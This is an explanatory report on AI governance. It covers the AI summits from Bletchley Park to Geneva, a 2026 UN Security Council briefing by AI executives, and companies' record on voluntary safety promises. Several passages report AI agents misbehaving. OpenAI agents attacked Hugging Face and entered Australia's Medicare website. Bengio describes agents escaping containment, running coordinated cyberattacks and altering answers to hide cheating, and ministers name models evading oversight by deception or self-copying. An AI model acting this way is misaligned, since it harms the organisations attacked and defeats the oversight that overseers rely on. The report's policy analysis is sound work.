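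Trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it prioritised speculative future risks over harms AI was already causing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives at the meeting. She welcomed the plans for testing but warned that governments risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported.

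### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, a more modest event. Heads of government met by video on 21 May and ministers met in person the next day. President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted a "safe, innovative, and inclusive" approach to AI and promised that Korea would set up its own safety institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*.

Eleven private-sector participants joined the leaders' video session at the Seoul summit, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon Web Services and the Korean companies Samsung and Naver, according to ANKASAM's *World leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*. The ministers heard from company deputies, including Tom Lue of Google DeepMind and Jason Kwon of OpenAI (Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*). Kwon apologised to the Australian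 Parliament two years later. The companies' main contribution to the summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts that governments signed. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, in *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, called adding innovation and inclusivity the summit's biggest achievement, because the British had concentrated on safety alone. In an annex, the same governments said they wanted to build an international network for the science of AI safety.

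Twenty-seven countries and the EU supported the longer ministerial statement. China signed neither text. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, were also missing from the statement's signatories, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. Some of the missing governments may not have attended, so the lack of a signature does not prove that they refused to sign.

The ministers were more specific about danger than the Bletchley signatories had been. They named two kinds of severe risk: a model that could help people outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which such risks would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, which was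 the closest that anything governments signed in the series came to setting a deadline for safety work.

### Paris, February 2025

France, with India as co-chair, called its meeting the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron's government organised it around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. Macron also wanted to show that France was a good place to build AI, and announced €109 billion of investment, most of it private money for data centres and other infrastructure.

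Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the Paris summit. Pichai said the biggest risk might be missing out on what AI could do, which was much closer to the host's view than to the Bletchley Declaration.

About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said that the text was not clear enough about global governance in practice and did not deal adequately with national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, by contrast, thought that governments already worried too much about risk. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

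The Paris summit statement included one short paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the signatories commended the work at Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to reliable information. The statement contained none of the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to prepare by then.

In a statement on 11 February, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, security risks and economic disruption. He thought that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems might together resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people, and that governments were moving too slowly for that. He also asked governments to enforce openness about the safety policies that companies had promised to publish.

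Keeping democracies ahead would also benefit Anthropic commercially, but Amodei was right that the safety work had stalled, because governments had not finished the task they set themselves in Seoul. Unions and campaigners had used the same phrase as Amodei to describe Bletchley Park, but for nearly the opposite reason. They had wanted more discussion of jobs, rights and present harms, and France gave those subjects more attention.

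### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the Global South, lasted six days and drew hundreds of thousands of people, by far the largest crowd of any of the summits. According to Kapoor's *India AI summit* (2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi said the world must "democratize AI" and presented a framework that combined ethics and accountability with national sovereignty and wide access. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Pichai attended, but Jensen Huang withdrew.

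The executives' keynotes covered India's prospects and the arrival of much more powerful AI, as Perrigo reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026). Amodei suggested advanced AI might give India economic growth of 25 per cent a year, though he conceded that the figure might sound absurd. Altman said early forms of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be only a couple of years away. Hassabis thought AI with general human-level abilities could arrive within five years. The hall was more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons.

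The pictures reached more people than the speeches. Modi had a line of executives on stage hold hands and raise them, but Altman and Amodei, who stood next to each other, raised separate fists.

Companies announced many deals and investments that week. OpenAI began a programme for India with the Tata Group, one of the country's largest companies, and formed partnerships with Indian universities. Google DeepMind agreed to work with government agencies on science and education, while its parent company, Alphabet, said it would invest in fibre-optic cables to India. Nvidia announced work with local manufacturers and service providers, according to Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026). Anthropic, which had criticised the Paris summit a year earlier, opened an office in Bengaluru and announced a partnership with the Indian technology company Infosys.

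Some executives called for regulation too. Altman said the world urgently needed safeguards, as it had for other powerful technologies, and might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate countries on AI. Hassabis asked for "smart regulation" of the real risks. But Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He then encouraged other countries to build their AI on American technology, telling them it would still be theirs.

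The companies and the White House therefore disagreed about governance while selling the same products. The critics' point about Altman's 2023 licence proposal applies here too, because his own government had no intention of joining an international agency. Still, he had about the best audience he could have found, since only governments can create such an agency and many of their leaders were there. Those leaders had little influence, however. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Perrigo that other countries cannot force a global discussion because companies build frontier models almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

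The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed the summit's declaration by a day and predicted at least 70 signatories. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, although China had been almost absent from the event. The United States could sign without contradicting Kratsios because the text was voluntary and set up no body to govern AI. The Indian government also announced "frontier AI commitments" by companies on sharing data about how people use AI and improving AI in neglected languages. The commitments did not explicitly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate governments on AI risks.

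Alexandra Reeves Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had also attended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris. She told Axios that she had seen "dwindling focus on concrete deliverables" from one summit to the next, and little effort to build each on the last. The abandoned thresholds from Seoul support her criticism. She credited the Indian organisers with including more voices, but said that this was not enough and that hosts had to make sure the summits "aren't simply trade shows".

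India argued for a wider agenda because AI will affect billions of people whose governments had little part in the earlier discussions. It wanted them to share in the benefits and offered its own cheap, large-scale digital public services as a model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the summit's slogan of welfare and happiness for all, and said that no Western summit with that slogan would be taken seriously. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, was less impressed and still waiting for discussions of lost jobs, electricity and the effect on artists. Her complaint is damaging because she judged the summit by India's own aims. India has a vast technology workforce, and the chief executives on stage were promoting tools that might replace some of it.

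### Did the summits move from safety to investment?

Axios dated the shift from safety towards business to Paris, and Kapoor described the series in 2026 as a "trade fair where safety is just one aspect". The texts that governments signed give a slightly different picture:

| Summit | Signatories of the main texts | Extreme risks in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models |
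| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); not China | Weapons and escape from human oversight, with a plan to set thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and bodies, including China; not the US or Britain | A short paragraph on trust and safety, with no thresholds |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | A general call for secure and trustworthy AI |

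Safety clearly became less prominent in these documents, but investment did not replace it. The Paris declaration dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, the environment and cooperation, and India's main theme was sharing the benefits. Companies and host governments announced investments during the same week, but a country could sign either declaration without promising a company anything.

The date of the shift away from safety is also debatable. Innovation and inclusivity entered the main text in Seoul, nine months before Paris, yet the ministers in Seoul also wrote the most detailed account of extreme risks in the series, so a broader agenda did not have to displace safety. The larger change came between Seoul and Paris, when a new US administration hostile to AI regulation took office and France, later followed by India, took over from hosts that had made safety institutes a priority.

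At Bletchley Park, executives spent part of the second day in a closed meeting with governments that wanted to test their companies' models. By the New Delhi summit, the best-known events were keynotes, a group photograph and partnerships. The companies did not choose the new agenda, but they had good reason to like it, because a host that wants data centres is less likely to embarrass the people who might build them.

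The wider agenda brought in more governments. Signatories rose from 28 countries at the first summit to more than 80 at the fourth. Many of the newcomers have no frontier AI company and little reason to attend a meeting about testing frontier models. But the text had to be general enough for all of them to sign. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, told Perrigo that full global agreement on how to govern AI was "a far cry from reality" and that the main problem was bringing countries and companies together at all.

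### What lasted: the institutes and the report

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit, and the United States announced one the same week. The British institute's first task was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The institute grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier in 2023, so the summit was only partly responsible for it. But the summit let Britain launch the institute publicly in front of the companies whose models it needed, and they promised to work with it.

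Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that governments agreed in Seoul to connect such institutes in a network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and five other countries. That same month, Korea opened the institute that Yoon had promised. The members share testing methods and run joint exercises, so each doesn't have to develop its own way to test, for instance, whether a model can help a hacker.

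The word "safety" has mostly disappeared from the names of the government AI safety institutes and their international network. Britain renamed its institute three days after the Paris summit closed, the United States renamed its own in June 2025, and the network adopted a name about measurement and evaluation that December. The institutes continued to test AI models, and companies' participation remained voluntary.

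The other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report. At the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a survey of the scientific evidence on frontier AI, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. An interim version appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before Paris, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi. About 100 experts contribute. They describe what researchers know about the abilities and risks of advanced AI, where researchers disagree and how well safeguards work, but leave policy recommendations to governments.

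The schedule has been useful because even a host with little interest in catastrophic risk has received an up-to-date account of it just before its summit. The report also gives legislators a source on AI risk that no company wrote, although its authors, like everyone else, depend on companies for much of their information about the newest models. Its support is not secure either. Time magazine reported that the US government declined to back the second edition after supporting the first.

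### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028, according to Swissinfo. The theme in Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives equal weight to two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for everyone, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. That puts safety higher than it was in Paris or New Delhi, though the word "use" could leave out accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Swiss have deliberately left room in the plan for new developments, so they could still add such accidents to it.

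Switzerland's federal department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations for the Geneva summit, together with the foreign and economic departments. Its head, Albert Rösti, attended the Bletchley Park and Paris summits and wants Geneva to establish stable processes for international dialogue on AI, NDTV reported. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the work and bring in senior participants. Running CERN, which belongs to many governments, gave her some preparation for a summit whose members rarely agree.

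The Swiss Federal Council estimates in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. When the government first described its plans in 2025, it hoped to avoid extra public spending by using existing budgets, outside contributions and sponsors. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Federal Councillor Albert Rösti was convinced the summit would succeed despite a rather small budget.

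The Swiss Federal Council has made a rule that financial contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This is a sensible precaution for an event about companies that can easily afford to sponsor it. As worded in August 2026, the rule does not stop AI companies from becoming sponsors. It would be easier to trust if the government also published who paid and how much.

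Companies will take part alongside governments, international organisations, academics and civil society. They can also join "Road to Geneva", a series of consultations and other events in the months before the summit. Digitalswitzerland, a Swiss association that promotes digital technology, is an official partner and is planning a large side event, according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN event where companies and researchers demonstrate uses of AI, so executives will again have somewhere to show their products. The August plan does not mention a closed session between governments and developers like the one at Bletchley Park.

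## What did AI chief executives ask of the UN Security Council?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked UN Security Council members to agree on common standards for testing advanced AI and a way to report serious incidents. Amodei also proposed a worldwide ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Britain and France wanted international rules, the United States rejected any new global structure, and the meeting ended without an agreement. Two days later the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, outside the UN.

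### What the Council can do about AI

The Security Council has 15 members. Five of them (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) hold permanent seats and can veto its decisions. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and presidents often use their turn to hold a meeting on a subject they care about. Under the Council's rules, it may invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. In practice, the president proposes the speakers and other members can object. Each guest gives a short speech, and then the members read out statements. They rarely question guests closely, so executives face less scrutiny there than before a Senate committee.

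The Security Council has far more formal power than an AI summit. If nine members vote in favour and no permanent member uses its veto, the Council can declare a threat to international peace, impose sanctions and give orders that every UN member state must follow. In 2004 it passed resolution 1540, which required all states to ban terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could in theory pass a similar resolution on AI, but the United States or China, the two countries that lead AI development, could veto it. Governments would also have to turn the resolution into national law before it bound a company.

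The Council is also badly prepared for the subject, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). It has no regular source of technical advice on AI, and its founders designed it to deal with identifiable attackers, whereas private companies run many of the systems that now matter. The center thinks the permanent members disagree too much to create a dedicated AI committee, so it recommends recurring briefings instead. It sees some value in discussion because an idea such as "meaningful human control" can slowly become international law when governments keep repeating it.

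### The earlier meetings

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the first meeting that the few big companies leading the AI race could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems "we don't yet understand" (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). He thought the most useful step was to develop tests for what the systems could do and how people might misuse them. Amodei asked for much the same thing three years later.

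In 2024 the industry speaker was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who took nearly the opposite view. He defended freely available models and said there was "no evidence" that current AI posed an existential risk, according to the United Nations summary. South Korea held a third meeting in September 2025, where developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

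### Who spoke in September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting on the 23rd. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio spoke first, as co-chair of a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly had created the year before. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also briefed the members.

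Two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, almost certainly did not speak. Reuters had reported that they would brief the Council, and Zhang (2026) repeated this on the day in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. But a French official had already given a list of four speakers that included neither company, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Accounts of the meeting mention only those four. All three companies that spoke are American, so the Council heard no Chinese developer say whether it would accept the tests that Amodei and Altman proposed.

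### Amodei's three proposals

Amodei told the Council that AI had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at Anthropic in four years. He named two global risks, misuse and loss of control, and said that badly managed AI could endanger "humanity as a whole". He then proposed three areas for cooperation, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes.

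He began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced these weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and resolution 1540 deals with private groups. A ban would therefore be fairly easy to sign and would change little on its own. It would do more if it specified what governments must require of developers, such as testing each new model for dangerous biological knowledge and preventing users from accessing it. States would have to write those requirements into law. They would also have to decide what to do about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

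Amodei also asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most capable models and check that others were keeping their commitments. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) adds that he wanted the evaluations to keep pace with the technology. This proposal is the hardest of his to carry out. The British and American testing institutes see new models only because companies let them, so states would first need a legal right of access at home. Then they would have to let foreign or neutral inspectors examine systems with obvious military uses. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and talks on adding checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. AI might be even harder to verify, since a company can copy and hide a finished model as a file. The large data centres that train such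 models are harder to hide, so inspectors would probably start there.

The last proposal was for common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security. States would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report one, and require companies to tell a national authority. Governments set an encouraging precedent when they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But Swedish instruments had detected the radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident, while nobody in Australia noticed an OpenAI agent inside the Medicare website. A notification rule for AI would have to require companies to look for incidents as well as report them.

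### Altman on losing control and concentrating power

Altman described two ways AI could go badly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. People could lose control of the future to AI, or a person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else.

He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This would be a promise of good behaviour if companies judged the evidence themselves, but if a government judged it, the requirement would closely resemble the licence that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 and the government approvals he urged Congress to reject in June 2026.

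His requests to states overlapped with Amodei's. He wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and quick, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also proposed secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities and threats. In New Delhi that February, he had suggested that the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but press accounts of the Council briefing don't mention a new agency.

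A secure channel of the kind Altman described would have helped OpenAI, which had reported the Medicare breach to an ordinary public inbox. Australia made the breach public on the day of the briefing. Governments would need to staff such a channel around the clock and trust one another not to exploit the weaknesses they learned about. That trust would be hard to establish between countries that spy on each other.

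Altman argued that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments "accountable to the people they serve" should shape those decisions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This principle is awkward to put to the Security Council because China and Russia, which hold vetoes there, do not have democratically accountable governments.

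He also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its development on its own before because of safety concerns. For example, the company announced in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported at the time.

### Delangue's case for openness

Delangue's company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the summer's best-known attack. By its count, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days. Delangue told the Council that the attack showed the world needed stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the records of each step an agent takes. US legislators had asked OpenAI for such logs in August and had not received them. To make sharing compulsory, states would need laws setting out who may see the records and how to remove a victim's data or a reusable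 method of attack from them.

Delangue's larger argument was that the main danger lies in the "asymmetry of powerful AI", with attackers stronger than defenders and a few companies or countries stronger than everyone else. He wanted wider use of open-source tools to spread the technology. As an example, he said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards meant to hinder attackers had therefore hindered a company under attack. But a model with fewer restrictions is also more useful to attackers, and Hugging Face, whose business is hosting openly available models, would profit from what Delangue recommended. States could follow his recommendation without a treaty, mostly by not restricting open models, but this may be hard to combine with an enforceable ban on AI-made biological weapons.

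Delangue also objected to arguments based on fear. He thought "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" frightened the public and led to poor decisions about a useful technology. Altman partly agreed, saying some people in the industry had made remarks so dystopian that they sounded like the plots of bad science fiction films. Frightened governments may well write bad rules, but the attack on Hugging Face did happen, and Bengio could base a case for alarm on the agents' recorded behaviour.

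### Bengio on the race between companies

Bengio told the ambassadors that agents built by leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people saw the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He said the companies admitted that their products carried catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions".

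He then disputed the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going. He said the race was "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices, and that they could slow down, as they had said they would if they could.

Amodei, who spoke later, partly agreed. He said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to ensure each technology it released was safe, but that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". Altman's statement about OpenAI also supports Bengio, as does Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model. A company can therefore slow down alone, but this may not make the world safer, because a rival can use the time to catch up. The companies could avoid that by slowing down together, but in the United States an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Governments could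 remove that obstacle or impose the same limits on everyone.

Bengio preferred to involve governments, calling for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting system and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. His proposals on incidents closely resemble the executives'. Licensing goes further because it would let officials refuse permission. Each state would need a regulator with the expertise and legal power to do so.

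### How the Council's members responded

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were telling governments that they could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We cannot ignore them because they are right". He wanted a single set of global standards and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community had to regulate AI as it had the atom. Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'* reports that Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that "today's hesitation" could become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

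The United States opposed this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global governance structures. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", Kratsios said. He thought the Council should only share good practice so that countries could build their own expertise. The Council does have little expertise of its own, but verification of the kind Amodei proposed is one way for governments to gain it.

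China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more welcoming but not very specific. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for giving development and security equal weight. He also said that countries should be free to choose whose AI they use, which matters to China because its companies compete with American ones for customers abroad. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said at the first meeting in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

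The members reached no international agreement and set no common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. France could choose the subject and the speakers, but the United States could veto any binding resolution. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

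### What had followed by December

The quickest result came from Washington, where Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman attended the dinner afterwards. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, with another exchange due by November. China's statement described these talks simply as an AI dialogue.

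The channel covers part of what Amodei and Altman had asked for. It connects the two countries whose companies build most of the leading models, and it doesn't require negotiation among all the UN's members. But it doesn't help a third country such as Australia. In earlier talks, the two sides had discussed incidents serious enough to affect national security, so a breach as small as the Medicare one might not have qualified even if it had affected both governments. Each government can also report only what it knows about incidents at its own companies, and the United States still had no general law requiring companies to report AI incidents.

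Britain took the demand for common standards to the G20, where no country has a legal veto but governments normally decide by consensus. To win agreement there on his "Manchester Compact", Andy Burnham will need the United States to accept at least some of what Kratsios rejected in New York.

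## Have the companies kept the promises they made to governments?

The companies have kept some of their promises, but for many others nobody can tell whether they have. Researchers found public evidence that 16 companies had done about half of what they promised the White House from 2023 on. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. The first deadlines in the newest set of promises, the White House accord of September 2026, are at the end of December.

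### Four sets of promises

| | Who promised | What they promised | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | No date | Nobody named |
| Bletchley understanding, 2023 | 10 companies | To work with governments on testing new models before release | No date | Government testers, if they get access |
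| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | To set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Nobody named |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | First dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | An auditor the company hires, and its own board |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises at a meeting with President Biden, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They agreed to look for dangers in their models before release and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model. They also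 promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The first version of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Few of the September group were likely to build one, and the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than each company's own best.

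The White House had no clear way to enforce the promises. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the government would use "every lever that we have" but also needed legislation. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies.

### How researchers scored the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies. The three-page commitments did not define success, so the researchers turned phrases taken word for word from the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, and protect children? To pass the first, a company had to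 publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them each scored every company on every indicator independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got one point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero if they did not or if the researchers found none.

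The score is the number of points divided by 30. OpenAI's works out like this:

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 2 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-made sound and images | 4 | 4 | 92% |
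| Report publicly on models | 7 | 5 | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 3 | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 53% |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, or 83.3 per cent, the highest of any company. It lost points for having no published programme to detect insider threats, for not reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses, for not showing that it empowered its trust and safety teams and, like every other company, for not helping citizens understand the technology. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, has more than twice the weight of testing for dangers, which has three.

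Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, compared with an average of 53. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, took the top six places.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in the summary and 23 per cent in the results, because Palantir has no points in the text and full marks in the tables. The ranking is the same with either figure, and the overall average still rounds to 53 per cent. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest average, 34 per cent, which surprised the researchers because a company gains nothing by keeping a reward secret. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through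 their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-made content, is inflated. Half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and most of these got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, which was still the best result for any commitment.

### What public documents cannot show

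A company could score zero without breaking its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. According to the paper's text, 11 companies scored no points for protecting model weights. Some of them may guard their weights well, and others had few models of their own to guard.

A point does not prove that a company kept its promise. Wang and colleagues could read a security policy but not see whether staff followed it. They also gave credit for a positive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. On other points they were stricter than the companies. Meta counted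 publishing material about its models as sharing information on risks, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because that would require knowing what the companies would have done without them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45. The researchers suspect the gap arose because the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

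Finally, the rubric doesn't measure safety. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models for dangers, and 18 months after the cut-off its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The score covered an earlier generation of models, but a legislator who relied on it would have had little warning.

Anthropic publishes a page listing its commitments and what it has done about each one, and the researchers recommended that other companies do the same. They also wanted governments to word future promises precisely, fit them to each kind of company, and require companies to report publicly on their progress.

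### Testing before release

The Bletchley understanding was vaguer than the White House commitments, because governments and companies did not agree on which models the testers would see, for how long, or what would happen if a model did badly. In April 2024, five months after the summit, Politico reported that the British institute was still struggling to get access to new models before release.

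Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. But in 2026 the White House reportedly requested that new models be withheld from British testers, which suggests that the companies may not be free to keep this promise. On the whole, the largest developers have cooperated with testers more than they did in 2023, but they or their government can change the terms.

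### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. The 16 original signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers, and four more joined later. They promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

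By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. METR, which keeps a list of these policies, had already counted 12 that March, so the companies that missed the deadline had made little progress since. All the leading American developers were among the 12, though xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It said it would finish the document within three months and took about six.

The quality of the frameworks is a bigger problem than their number. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies had neither put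 a number on the risk they would accept nor said what level of capability would make them pause development. Both are central to the Seoul commitments, so a company can meet the deadline and still leave out most of what it promised.

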